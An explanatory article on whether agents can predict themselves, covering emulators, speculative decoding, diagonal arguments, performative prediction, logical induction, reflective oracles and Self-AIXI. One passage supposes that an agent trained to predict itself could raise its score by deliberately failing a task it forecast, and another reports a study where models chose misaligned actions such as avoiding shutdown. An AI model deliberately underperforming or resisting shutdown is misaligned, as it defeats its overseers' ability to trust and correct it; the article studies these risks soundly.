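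How much the regress matters depends on how long each level of reasoning takes compared with the level below it. If each level takes a hundredth of the time, an endless stack of levels adds only about 1% to the total, but if each takes just as long, the reasoning never finishes. Emulation is usually close to the first case, since calculating an expected improvement takes a tiny fraction of a second and a climate run can take 17 hours. An agent deciding whether to think for one more second has much less time for that decision. It would need a very simple rule or one learned in advance, like the opening choice of Kassenaar and colleagues' model.

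### Letting the simulator check the emulator's proposals

An emulator can also save time without changing the final answer, if the full simulation checks its proposals in the right way. In 2005, Andrés Christen and Colin Fox introduced *delayed acceptance* for the sampling algorithms that scientists use to find settings that fit a measurement. These algorithms move between settings so that, in the long run, they spend time at each in proportion to its probability. The ordinary version proposes a random move, runs the simulator at the new setting, and accepts the move with probability min(1, r), where r is the new setting's probability divided by the current one's.

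Delayed acceptance adds a test that needs only the emulator. The proposal passes this test with probability min(1, r̂), where r̂ is the emulator's estimate of r. The simulator runs only if the proposal passes, and the algorithm then accepts the move with probability min(1, r/r̂), which corrects for the emulator's error.

Suppose the new setting is a fifth as probable as the current one, but the emulator's estimate is a tenth. The proposal passes the first test 10% of the time and, because r/r̂ is 2, always passes the second. For a move in the opposite direction, r is 5 and r̂ is 10, so the proposal always passes the first test and passes the second half the time. The algorithm therefore accepts 10% of moves one way and 50% the other way. The ratio of these rates is one fifth, which matches the ratio of the true probabilities. The emulator's error makes the algorithm move less often, but doesn't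 change the proportion of time it spends at each setting. The first test also avoids 90% of the simulator runs for proposed moves to the less likely setting.

The method stays exact as long as the emulator never gives zero probability to a setting that could be right. But the algorithm must still run the simulator before accepting any move, and these runs must happen one after another. Roberts and colleagues therefore recommend such methods mainly for simulators that need only a moderate amount of computation. Some algorithms save more runs by using the simulator only when the emulator's uncertainty passes a threshold and relying on the emulator otherwise, but they generally give up the guarantee of an exact answer.

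Speculative decoding applies a similar idea to language models. Normally a large model runs once for each token it writes. In speculative decoding, a faster draft model writes several tokens, and the large model then calculates its own probabilities for all those positions in one parallel run. If the draft model gave a token probability q and the large model gives it p, the algorithm keeps the token with probability min(1, p/q). At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the tokens for which p is greater than q, with probability proportional to p − q. As *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position* (2026) notes, the output then has exactly the large model's distribution.

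A case with two possible tokens shows why.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Large model's probability, p | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Draft model's probability, q | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of keeping it if drafted | 1 | 0.6 |
| Drafted and kept | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Added as a replacement | 0.2 | 0 |
| Final probability | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The algorithm keeps 80% of the drafted tokens. *LK Losses* (2026) shows that this acceptance rate equals the sum, over all tokens, of the smaller of p and q. The algorithm always replaces the other 20% with token 1, because that is the only token whose probability the draft model set too low. A worse draft model would cause more rejections and slow down generation, but the final probabilities would be the same.

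At 80% acceptance, a four-token draft yields an average of 3.4 tokens per run of the large model, including the one the large model adds. If drafting a token takes a tenth as long as running the large model, writing becomes about 2.4 times as fast. A draft model with higher acceptance doesn't always make writing faster. One with 90% acceptance that takes three tenths as long as the large model to draft a token would yield 4.1 tokens per run, but writing would be only 1.9 times as fast. *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* (2026) therefore warns against treating acceptance as a measure of speed.

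Acceptance rates depend on the models and the text. *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (Abdellatif, 2026) used a small 2023 model to draft for a larger one and found that task type predicted acceptance better than how far ahead the token was. Chat had the highest acceptance rate even though its next tokens were the most uncertain. Some researchers have found that acceptance falls over long texts when the draft model was trained on shorter ones. Neural emulators fail similarly when they extrapolate beyond their training data.

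### Models that draft for themselves

The draft model can also be part of the large model. *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026) describes two such systems, Kangaroo and Draft & Verify. Kangaroo drafts from the model's early layers, the first stages of its calculation, while Draft & Verify skips some intermediate layers. *KnapSpec* (2026) chooses which layers to use by weighing their contribution against the time they take.

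These systems are perhaps the closest working examples of an AI system that predicts its own output with less computation. They correspond to the kind of Approximate Self that follows a shortened version of the agent's reasoning, not the kind that learns from past results. The large model's check also measures the accuracy of every prediction it reaches.

Two differences limit the comparison. First, speculative decoding saves time but not much computation, because the large model still processes every token in the final text. An agent would predict its own deliberation to avoid that work altogether. Second, each prediction covers only a few tokens, and the check corrects any mistake before the next draft begins. Without checks, mistakes would build up over a long draft, as they do in a stepwise emulator. An unchecked draft might still predict the final answer well, because different wording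 can lead to the same conclusion, but the acceptance rate doesn't measure that.

### Searching an emulator selects its errors

The input that an emulator ranks first is probably one it overrates, as in the search for the design with the lowest drag. *Super Apriel* (2026) gives another example, from speculative decoding. It describes a language model that can use different methods of calculation in different layers, and faster combinations of methods can draft text for the full version. There were too many combinations to test, so the developers fitted a simple statistical model of the acceptance rate and used it to search for good ones.

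The effect can be large. Suppose an engineer compares 1,000 designs whose quality varies with a standard deviation of 1, and the emulator's errors are independent with the same standard deviation. The design with the highest prediction will appear about 4.6 above average. Half of that advantage comes from the emulator's error, so its true quality will be only about 2.3 above average. The best design is about 3.2 above average, but the emulator will usually rank another design first. With more candidates, the expected error for the top-ranked design grows, even though the emulator is just as accurate on a typical design.

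A Gaussian process with exactly the right prior would not have this bias. Its prediction at each input already averages over every function that fits the runs, and selecting an input by its prediction adds no information about the simulator. But the kernel is nearly always somewhat wrong, and a search through many inputs tends to find the places where this error makes the predictions too favourable. A held-out test on random inputs can easily miss these places.

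Standard practice is therefore to run the simulator at the input with the best prediction and report that output instead of the prediction. One more run takes little computation compared with simulating every candidate. If the output is disappointing, the engineer adds it to the emulator's data and searches again. Expected improvement includes this check automatically, since the simulator is run at every input it selects. If the simulator's output is partly random, choosing the best of several simulated inputs brings back a smaller version of the same bias, and the chosen input needs a fresh run.

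An agent could do the same by using its self-model to compare many plans quickly, then thinking the top-rated plan through in full before acting. This would catch a plan that the self-model had rated too high, but it would not recover a good plan that the self-model had rated too low. The agent would also need to have all the information for its full deliberation already, so it could not fully check a plan that depends on a choice it will make next month using facts it does not yet have.

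## Can any system predict itself more cheaply than by running itself?

Many systems can often predict themselves with less computation than a full run would take. But no method can correctly predict every system's decisions without sometimes taking longer than the system itself. The proof concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out a useful emulator, which only has to be right often and give a realistic margin of error. A more practical difficulty is that an agent may behave differently after reading a forecast of its own behaviour.

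### A decider that does the opposite

The physicist Seth Lloyd (2013) sets out the proof in *A Turing test for free will*. A *decider* here is a program that reads a description of a problem and answers yes or no. It has a time limit, T, and silence at the deadline counts as no. Every decider has a number, and a decider can receive any number as its problem, including its own. The proof has four steps:

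1. Suppose that a general method exists which predicts any decider's answer to any problem, is always right and always finishes within T.
2. Use it to build a new decider, C. Given the number k, C predicts how decider k would answer problem k, and then gives the opposite answer.
3. Reversing an answer takes almost no time, so C also finishes within T. C is therefore one of the deciders that the method covers, and it has a number, c.
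4. Give C the number c. The method predicts C's answer and C gives the opposite one, so the method is wrong. This contradicts the first step, so no such method exists.

Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument, because C reverses the answers on the diagonal of a table such as this one:

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | yes | no | no |
| Decider 2 | no | no | yes |
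| Decider 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| C | no | yes | no |

C differs from decider 1 on problem 1, from decider 2 on problem 2, and so on down the list, so it cannot be any of the deciders in the full table. But if the method existed, C would have to be one of them.

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns used this kind of argument in 1965 to study how much time computations need. They also showed that C's answers can be computed in roughly T² steps, so a predictor can succeed if it has much more time than the deciders. Without a time limit, the argument becomes Alan Turing's proof that no program can always tell whether another program will ever finish.

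Lloyd presents the proof as a precise version of two older ideas. Karl Popper argued in 1950 that paradoxes like those in Kurt Gödel's work on logic could prevent a system from predicting its own future. In 1960 Donald MacKay suggested that a free choice is logically indeterminate. Wolpert (2017) proves in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* that some limits on prediction apply to any device inside the universe it predicts, even one more powerful than any computer. For example, no device can correctly answer "yes" or "no" to the question "Will you answer 'no' to this question?"

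### Worst cases and typical cases

Lloyd's proof means that no general method can predict every decision correctly without sometimes taking longer than the decider. A method that always finishes in time will be wrong infinitely often, because the same contrary program can be written in endlessly many ways. These failures may still be a tiny share of all decisions, and Lloyd accepts that better algorithms can reach lower and lower failure rates.

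Lloyd also writes, "You can't short cut the decision making process", and adds that predicting a decision takes at least as much effort "on average" as making it. Neither claim follows from the proof. If a decider counts to a billion and then always answers yes, anyone who has read its code or seen a hundred of its answers can predict the next one at once. The average effort also depends on which decisions come up and how often, which the proof doesn't cover.

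Lloyd's appendix gives an example of a shortcut. For years Lloyd and his wife had lunch at the same restaurant in Santa Fe. Lloyd would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife always knew what he would order. She had learned from his past choices, as an emulator learns from past runs of a simulation, and didn't need to simulate his deliberation. Lloyd tells the story to show that other people can know what someone will choose before that person does. But the proof doesn't rule out Lloyd using his past orders to predict his own choice.

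An earlier dispute involved a similar confusion between "some" and "every". The philosopher Michael Scriven argued that a person determined to defy prediction (an "avoider") would be unpredictable in principle, because they could repeat the predictor's calculation and then do the opposite. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that the avoider needs enough computation to finish the predictor's calculation, while the predictor needs enough to work out what the avoider will do. Either can have enough to beat a given opponent, but Scriven had given no reason to think that both could finish their calculations when facing each other. Even if every predictor may have some avoider who can defeat it, it doesn't follow that a single avoider can defeat them all.

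By the same reasoning, a developer with far more computing power than an agent could predict even a contrary agent, as long as the forecast stayed secret. An agent predicting itself lacks this advantage, because any computation available to its self-model is also available to the rest of the agent.

A stronger barrier might exist, but nobody has proved it. In *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, Krumm and Müller (2021) conjecture, but could not settle, that a computer able to reproduce the output of every program must simulate most programs almost step by step. Even if the conjecture is true, it concerns exact reproduction by a machine that can handle any program. An emulator of one agent only has to be approximately right about the situations that agent is likely to meet.

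### Predicting at a coarser grain

Another way to save computation is to predict in less detail, as climate emulators already do. The physicist Stephen Wolfram has argued that many processes are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that the only way to find their exact state after a million steps is to carry out a million steps. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), asked whether the broad behavior of such processes can still be predicted.

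Israeli and Goldenfeld studied the 256 simplest cellular automata. Each is a row of cells containing 0 or 1, and a fixed rule updates every cell from its own value and those of its two neighbours. Under rule 146, a cell becomes 1 if the left neighbour, the cell itself and the right neighbour are 111, 100 or 001, and becomes 0 otherwise. The pattern looks random. They divided the cells into groups of three and counted a group as 1 only if all three of its cells were 1. The groups follow a much simpler rule, number 128, under which a group is 1 only if it and both neighbouring groups were 1 three steps earlier.

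The simplification works because, under rule 146, three 1s in a row can come only from five 1s in a row. Every solid stretch of 1s therefore loses one cell at each end in each step. We can tell without running the automaton that a stretch of 11 groups will be gone after 18 steps. The prediction leaves out the details of groups that mix 0s and 1s, where the complicated behaviour occurs.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarser version of 240 of the 256 rules, but some of these versions are about as complicated as the originals, so not all 240 rules became predictable. Rule 110 is the hardest case, because it can carry out any computation that a computer can. The only predictable version they found of it tracks the pattern 01010, which the rule never produces, so the forecast that this pattern will not appear is always right but almost useless. They tried and failed to find coarser versions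 of the other 16 rules, and do not know whether more computing power would have helped.

An agent could predict itself at a coarser grain by forecasting whether it will refuse a request but not how it will word the refusal, or how many of the next hundred tasks it will complete but not which ones. Israeli and Goldenfeld's method requires all the detailed states in one group to lead to the same group later. An agent's decisions break this condition whenever a small detail of a request reverses the outcome. An emulator can tolerate some exceptions because it gives probabilities. But a coarse forecast can also be accurate for the same reason as the forecast about 01010. For example, an agent may predict with near certainty that it will reply in English, but that won't help it plan.

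### When the agent reads the forecast

Lloyd's contrary decider works out a forecast of its own answer and then acts on it. Ordinary agents might respond to forecasts in milder ways. Suppose an agent sees a forecast, p, of the probability that its next piece of work will contain an error, and the higher the forecast, the more likely the agent is to check the work. To keep the numbers simple, let it check with probability p. Unchecked work contains an error 90% of the time and checked work 30% of the time. The actual probability of an error, once the agent has read the forecast, is then:

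g(p) = 0.9(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.9 − 0.6p

The forecast is accurate only if p = g(p). A value of p that satisfies this equation is a *fixed point* of g.

An emulator fitted to the agent's unchecked work would forecast 0.9. The agent reads this, usually checks its work, and makes errors only 36% of the time. If the developers refit the emulator to the new results, it forecasts 0.36, so the agent checks less and its error rate rises again. Further refits give:

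| Refits so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast shown | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Actual probability of an error | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

The fixed point is 0.5625. Each refit multiplies the difference between the forecast and the fixed point by −0.6, so the forecasts alternate above and below it, getting closer each time. After ten refits, the forecast is within about 0.002 of the fixed point.

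A steeper response prevents this. Suppose g(p) = 1.1 − 1.2p, cut off at 0 and 1. A forecast of 0.5 would be accurate, but each refit multiplies the forecast's difference from 0.5 by −1.2. Starting from 0.6, the forecasts go to 0.38, 0.64 and 0.33, and the swings grow until the forecast alternates between 0 and 1. At a slope of exactly −1, the swings stay the same size.

Smaller updates can stop the swings. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on such feedback, describes a retraining method that slows the updates and prevents large jumps. If the developers move the forecast only halfway to the latest result each time, it goes from 0.6 to 0.49 and then to 0.501. They could also treat the displayed forecast as another input to the emulator by showing the agent several forecasts, fitting a curve for g to its behaviour, and solving p = g(p) directly.

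### When an accurate forecast exists

If g is continuous, at least one accurate forecast exists. Since g(0) is at least 0 and g(1) is at most 1, g(p) must equal p for some p between 0 and 1, inclusive. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use Brouwer's fixed point theorem to extend this to forecasts with any finite number of outcomes. If the absolute value of g's slope always stays below some fixed number less than 1, there is exactly one accurate forecast.

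With a steep upward slope, there may be several accurate forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, when its readers withdraw their money if a run seems likely. In their formula, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would all be accurate. If the newspaper keeps updating its forecast to match its readers' reaction, it ends at 0.1 when it starts below 0.6 and at 0.9 when it starts above. The newspaper cannot choose between these two forecasts on accuracy alone, although the bank's survival may depend on which one it prints.

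A deterministic contrarian has no fixed point. If the forecast probability p of its acting is below one half, it acts, so g(p) = 1. Otherwise it doesn't act, so g(p) = 0. Since g(p) never equals p, repeated refitting makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

Ismael argues in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* that it is physically possible to build a device that defies any forecast revealed to it. A forum post, *Fixed points and free will*, objects that physics seems to rule out true jumps in a device's response. For example, a real transistor's resistance changes continuously with voltage. If so, a real device of this kind would have a fixed point, a forecast that remains accurate when revealed, but this might not help the forecaster much. If the response fell from 1 to 0 as the forecast rose from 0.4999 to 0.5001, refitting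 would never settle on the accurate forecast. A software agent also reads its forecast as a string of digits, so its response can change completely from one number to the next.

Randomness would restore a fixed point. If the agent tosses a coin whenever the forecast is exactly one half, that forecast is accurate, though it doesn't help predict which way the agent will go. Reflective oracles, a formal tool for reasoning about agents that model each other, rely on this kind of randomisation.

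### Accurate forecasts and high scores

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of such feedback in *Performative Prediction*. In one of their examples, a bank charges a higher interest rate to borrowers it expects to default, which makes default more likely. They call a model *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data its own use produces, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. For a single probability scored by squared error, the stable forecasts are the fixed points of g. They prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model if the loss function is well behaved and people's behaviour is not too sensitive to the model. With squared error, this means that the slope of g is between −1 and 1. They also show that retraining can fail if any of the conditions is dropped.

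A stable forecast does not always score best. In the example of the agent that checks its work, the accurate forecast of 0.5625 has an expected squared error of 0.2461. A forecast of 0.545 is wrong, because it leads to an error rate of 0.573, but it scores slightly better, at 0.2455. It does so because it moves the error rate further from one half, which makes the outcome easier to predict. The difference is tiny here but can be larger. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random response functions with five possible outcomes each. On average, the forecast with the best score was a distance of 0.10 from the probabilities it brought about.

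This matters for an agent that developers train to predict itself, because the agent controls both the forecast and the behaviour. It could raise its score by becoming easier to predict, without learning anything about how it decides. At the extreme, an agent that always does what its forecast says has g(p) = p, so every forecast is accurate. For example, it could predict that it will fail a task and then fail on purpose.

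*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate prediction is always possible, and can be achieved efficiently, regardless of how the predictions affect behaviour. This is compatible with the contrarian example because the accuracy is statistical. A forecaster could choose at random between 0.49 and 0.51. The contrarian would act after the first and not after the second, so it would act half the time, which matches the average forecast. Each individual forecast would still be useless. Perdomo also shows that accurate predictions are often undesirable.

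### Do AI systems live up to descriptions of themselves?

Some evidence suggests that descriptions of AI in training text affect how AI systems behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on text that differed only in what it contained about AI. They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. The figure rose to 51% when about 1% of the training text was invented documents in which AI systems behaved badly in similar scenarios, and fell to 9% when the documents were about AI systems behaving well.

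The good examples also reduced misaligned choices from 40% to 6% on questions that none of the documents had been written to match. The bad examples had no effect on those questions. The documents described AI systems in general and shaped the models during training, so the experiment does not measure how an agent reacts to a forecast of its own next choice. It does suggest that developers should not assume g is flat. The feedback was self-fulfilling in these models, whereas the agent that checks its work tends to prove its forecasts wrong. Developers could measure the effect by giving the same agent the same tasks with different forecasts.

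The agent's log would also need to show which forecast the agent had seen each time. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) describes a worst case in which the people in the training sample fulfil a model's predictions while the wider population defies them. A self-model trained on an agent's log could go wrong in the same way if the agent followed the model's forecasts in the recorded cases but would resist them in others.

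### Hiding the forecast

The simplest way to prevent feedback is not to show the agent its forecast. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose a version of this for AI systems that only answer questions. Their "counterfactual oracle" chooses each answer as if nobody would read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains that the design occasionally withholds an answer from users, and that the oracle tries to give the best prediction for those occasions. The oracle therefore has no incentive to give a self-fulfilling answer.

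A hidden forecast is accurate only while it stays hidden. In the example, an agent that sees no forecast never checks its work, so the hidden forecast of its error rate is 0.9. Once the agent reads the forecast, the error rate falls to 0.36. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that such a forecast "describes the wrong world" for someone who reads it. This objection applies to an agent that wants a forecast for planning, because it has to read the forecast to use it.

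Hiding a forecast from an agent is also harder than hiding it from a person, because the self-model is part of the agent, which may be able to recompute the forecast, as Scriven's avoider does. Even a hidden forecast can change the agent's behaviour. If a scheduling program gives the agent more computing time whenever the self-model predicts a high error rate, the agent may make fewer errors. Hiding therefore works best for developers who want to monitor an agent without intervening.

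Feedback can also help, since a warning of errors makes them less likely. If fewer errors were the only aim, the best forecast to show the agent would be 1, which would reduce its error rate to 0.3. But that forecast would be false, and an agent that noticed this might stop responding to its forecasts.

Heitzig would let people read the oracle's answer but use a rule fixed in advance to select the set of probabilities it reports, so that the oracle could not choose among several accurate answers. Under a mild assumption about how people respond, this set is the range between the event's probability with no forecast and the fixed point reached by repeatedly updating the forecast from that probability. If the probability of a run on the bank were 0.3 with no forecast and repeated updating led to 0.1, the oracle would report the range from 0.1 to 0.3.

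*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) recommends forecasting the outcome separately for each possible response. In one of its examples, officials order social distancing if forecasters predict that Covid-19 cases will probably be high, and the distancing keeps cases low. No single forecast can be right, but a forecast of high cases without distancing and low cases with it is right whatever the officials do, provided that the forecast affects cases only through their decision.

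The agent in the example could likewise forecast an error rate of 0.9 for unchecked work and 0.3 for checked work. Both figures stay accurate after the agent reads them, and it needs them to decide whether checking is worth the time. However, they do not predict whether it will check. If it always does, its log will contain no unchecked work to test the 0.9 figure against.

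## How do formal theories let an agent hold beliefs about itself?

Formal theories let an agent hold beliefs about itself by choosing the beliefs and the agent's reaction to them together, so that the two are consistent. Logical induction does this for beliefs about mathematical statements, including statements about the reasoner's own probabilities. Reflective oracles do it for programs that predict each other. Self-predicting versions of AIXI, an idealised learning agent, do it for the agent's future actions.

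The theories' proofs cover far more kinds of computation than any emulator can handle. But the theories don't give an error bar for a particular belief after ten observations, and the computations they describe would take far too long to run.

### A market in mathematical statements

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner whose probabilities are prices in a market. For every mathematical statement, the market sells a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70%. Each day a slow theorem prover adds to the list of proved statements, and the aim is to set good prices long before the proofs arrive. Some statements are about programs, such as "this program returns 0 on input 32", and their prices express logical uncertainty.

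The traders in this market are also programs, which choose what to buy and sell based on past and current prices. A trader must be efficient, meaning its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. It *exploits* the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay below a fixed amount. Suppose the market always priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. A trader that bought one share a day would risk only what it spent before the sentence was proved, and would gain 50 cents every day after that.

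A *logical inductor* is a market that no efficient trader can exploit. This forces the prices to become consistent, even for statements that no trader understands. If a statement costs 40 cents and its negation costs 50 cents, a trader can buy both for 90 cents and be certain of receiving $1.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by describing a program that is one. Each day, the program simulates a growing collection of traders, holds each to a budget, and searches for prices at which their combined orders cannot make a significant profit. Suppose that at price p one trader offers to buy 10 × (0.7 − p) shares of a statement and another offers to buy 30 × (0.3 − p), where a negative number means selling. At a price of 0.4, the first buys three shares and the second sells three, so their combined profit is zero whether or not the statement is true. A trader that keeps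 losing uses up its budget and stops affecting the price. The prices are approximate, but the program limits the traders' combined profit on day n to 2⁻ⁿ dollars, so their total profit stays below $1.

### What a logical inductor learns

Suppose a slow program always returns 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. The only way to prove it for input n is to run the program, which might take 2ⁿ days. A logical inductor still learns the pattern. Its price on day n for "the program returns 0, 1 or 2 on input n" eventually stays close to $1. Otherwise a trader could keep buying these shares cheaply and profit when the runs finish.

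An emulator also generalises from finished runs to unfinished ones, but only through the kernel its user chose, whereas the traders in a logical inductor cover every pattern an efficient program can detect. Where no such pattern exists, the prices settle on how often such statements are true. If remote digits of pi have no such pattern, for example, the price of "the nth digit is 7" approaches 10 cents.

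Logical inductors are also well calibrated in the long run. Among statements priced near 80 cents, the share that are true converges to 80%, if it converges at all. Garrabrant and colleagues show why it might not, using groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 statements and so on, in which one unpredictable digit of pi makes a whole group true or false. The right price for every statement is 50 cents. But after four groups, 90% of the statements so far are in the fourth group, and these are either all true or all false, so the reasoner's record may look terrible even though its prices were right. An emulator's record can mislead in the same way when its errors are strongly correlated.

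A statement can also describe the market's own prices, which represent the inductor's beliefs. An example is "the price of statement A on day n is above 70 cents". For any series of such statements that an efficient program can write down, the inductor learns to price the true ones near $1 and the false ones near zero, except when the price in question is almost exactly 70 cents.

A logical inductor also trusts its later beliefs. Over time, its current price for a statement approaches its current expectation of any later price, so if it thinks a price is equally likely to move to 50 or 90 cents, it will set the price near 70 cents now. A Gaussian process with a fixed kernel has this property exactly, since its current prediction is the average of the predictions it might make after one more run. Roughly, on the supposition that it will later give a statement a probability above 95%, a logical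 inductor gives that statement at least 95%. This result covers the inductor's own later prices, not the beliefs of a different program it might build.

### A statement about its own price

A market might trade the statement "the price of this statement on day n is below 80 cents". Traders would buy it at 60 cents, because it would be true, and sell it at 90 cents, because it would be false. If a trader switched abruptly from buying to selling at 80 cents, the market could not settle at any price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require every trader's orders to change continuously with the price. This guarantees a fixed point, just as an agent's continuous response to forecasts of its behaviour guarantees that an accurate forecast exists.

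As n grows, the price of this statement on day n approaches 80 cents. It is sometimes slightly above and sometimes slightly below, with no pattern that an efficient trader can profit from. If the share of these statements that are true converges, it converges to 80%. The same method would give a probability near one half for the contrarian agent, which does the opposite of its forecast.

Self-trust needs an exception for statements about their own future prices. If tomorrow's price is exactly 50 cents, the statement "my price tomorrow will be below 50 cents" is false, so an inductor that conditions on that exact price rightly gives the statement a probability near zero. If it conditions only on the price being extremely close to 50 cents, it gives a probability of about one half.

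### No deadline for good beliefs

These results describe what happens eventually. Changing the prices on finitely many days cannot make a logical inductor exploitable, because it changes any trader's total gains by only a finite amount. The criterion therefore allows any prices for the first million days.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no program can calculate how long a logical inductor will take to recognise a theorem. Suppose a program could calculate the day after which the price of any provable statement stays above 99 cents, another day for 99.9 cents, and so on. The price of an unprovable statement always ends up short of $1, so it would miss one of these deadlines. Anyone could then find out whether a statement is provable by searching for a proof and a missed deadline at the same time. But logicians have long known that no program can determine this for every statement.

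The algorithm is also extremely slow, and users cannot direct it to the questions that matter to them, for example by telling it to work first on statements related to Goldbach's conjecture, a famous claim about prime numbers. Garrabrant and colleagues say they do not intend logical inductors for practical use. They compare their work to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. No computer can carry out that theory exactly, but it weights many predictors by their success, an idea common in machine learning.

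### Reflective oracles

Logical induction gives one reasoner probabilities that improve over time. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) ask how several programs could predict each other perfectly. In their example, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players are programs that use each other's code to simulate each other, neither finishes. Even if they could finish, they couldn't perfectly predict each other's fixed choices, because whichever player was going to lose would switch.

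Their solution is an *oracle*, an imaginary device that any of the programs can consult. It answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program M returns 1 greater than p?", where M may itself consult the same oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, and may answer at random if it is exactly p. An oracle that follows these rules for every question is *reflective*.

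The random answers remove the contradiction. Suppose a program asks whether it is more than 80% likely to return 1, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the answer is yes with probability q, the program returns 1 with probability 1 − q.

- If 1 − q were above 0.8, the oracle would have to answer yes every time. Then q would be 1, and the program would never return 1.
- If 1 − q were below 0.8, the oracle would have to answer no every time. Then q would be 0, and the program would always return 1.
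- If 1 − q is exactly 0.8, either answer is allowed, and the oracle can answer yes 20% of the time.

Only the last case is consistent, so the program returns 1 with probability 80%, the same number the market reached for the statement about its own price. Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that a single oracle can answer all such questions consistently.

An agent can choose between two actions by asking the oracle which has the higher expected payoff. When several agents do this, they play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone. In the matching game, each chooses heads half the time. The players' randomness comes from the oracle, so the theory can treat them as ordinary programs rather than a special kind of object.

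The oracle is an idealisation because it answers immediately about any program, however long the program runs, and can distinguish a probability of 0.8 from one of 0.8000001. The general existence proof doesn't show how to build one, but Fallenstein and colleagues give a method for some finite sets of questions, using any procedure for finding Nash equilibria. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) shows that the wider theory is *limit-computable*, which means that a program can produce guesses that converge on the right answer, but nobody can tell from the guesses how close they are.

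Sharing an oracle also gives the agents an unrealistic advantage. A game can have several Nash equilibria, and each has a reflective oracle that leads the players to it. Agents that consult the same oracle therefore agree on an equilibrium without communicating, while real agents would need some other way to agree.

### Replacing a plan with a self-model

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. It considers every environment that a program could describe, gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions, and plans its actions to maximise expected reward. Planning is a large part of the computation, because with four possible actions at each step, the agent has to choose among about 1.1 trillion sequences to plan 20 steps ahead, even before accounting for what it observes along the way.

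Catt and colleagues introduced a variant called Self-AIXI in 2023. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains that Self-AIXI predicts its own future behaviour instead of planning over all possible sequences of actions. It holds a list of candidate *policies*, or rules for choosing actions, and gives more weight to those that predicted its past actions well. These weighted policies form its self-model. The agent estimates the total reward from taking each possible next action and then behaving as the self-model predicts, and it chooses the action with the highest estimate. Because it chose its past actions in the same way, the self-model can learn to predict similar improvements in the future. Self-AIXI is the closest of these theories to emulation, with the agent's past actions corresponding to the simulation runs used to train an emulator.

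A poor self-model can make an agent choose badly and keep it from discovering the mistake. Suppose that going left earns 6 points, while going right leads to a second choice between 10 points and none. If the agent went right, it would take the 10 points. But if its self-model has no evidence about that second choice and gives each option a probability of one half, the agent expects only 5 points from going right. It therefore goes left every time and never collects the evidence that would correct its self-model.

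Occasional random actions solve this problem. If the agent acts at random one time in ten, it goes right 5% of the time, and after going right it takes the 10 points 95% of the time. The self-model learns this, the estimate for going right rises to 9.5, and the agent starts going right. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) adds this kind of exploration to Self-AIXI and proves that the resulting agent becomes nearly optimal in the long run. The proof avoids assumptions in the original argument by Catt and colleagues that the paper describes as unjustified.

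### The grain of truth

A Bayesian agent's beliefs contain a *grain of truth* if they give positive prior probability to the truth. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced the condition in 1993 for players learning about each other in repeated games. For a self-model, the condition means that the agent's real policy must be among the candidates it considers.

It is hard to ensure that the list includes the agent's real policy, because that policy depends on the list. Adding a missing policy changes the agent's beliefs, which may lead it to switch to another policy that is also missing. The list must already contain the best policies for agents that use it. Short lists can meet this condition trivially. For example, each player could be certain that the others will play a particular Nash equilibrium, but then the players would have nothing to learn.

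Catt and colleagues did not prove that Self-AIXI's list of policies contains its own policy. Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct a list that includes every computable policy, as well as the best policies for agents whose beliefs range over the list. They also use this list to build a self-predicting agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

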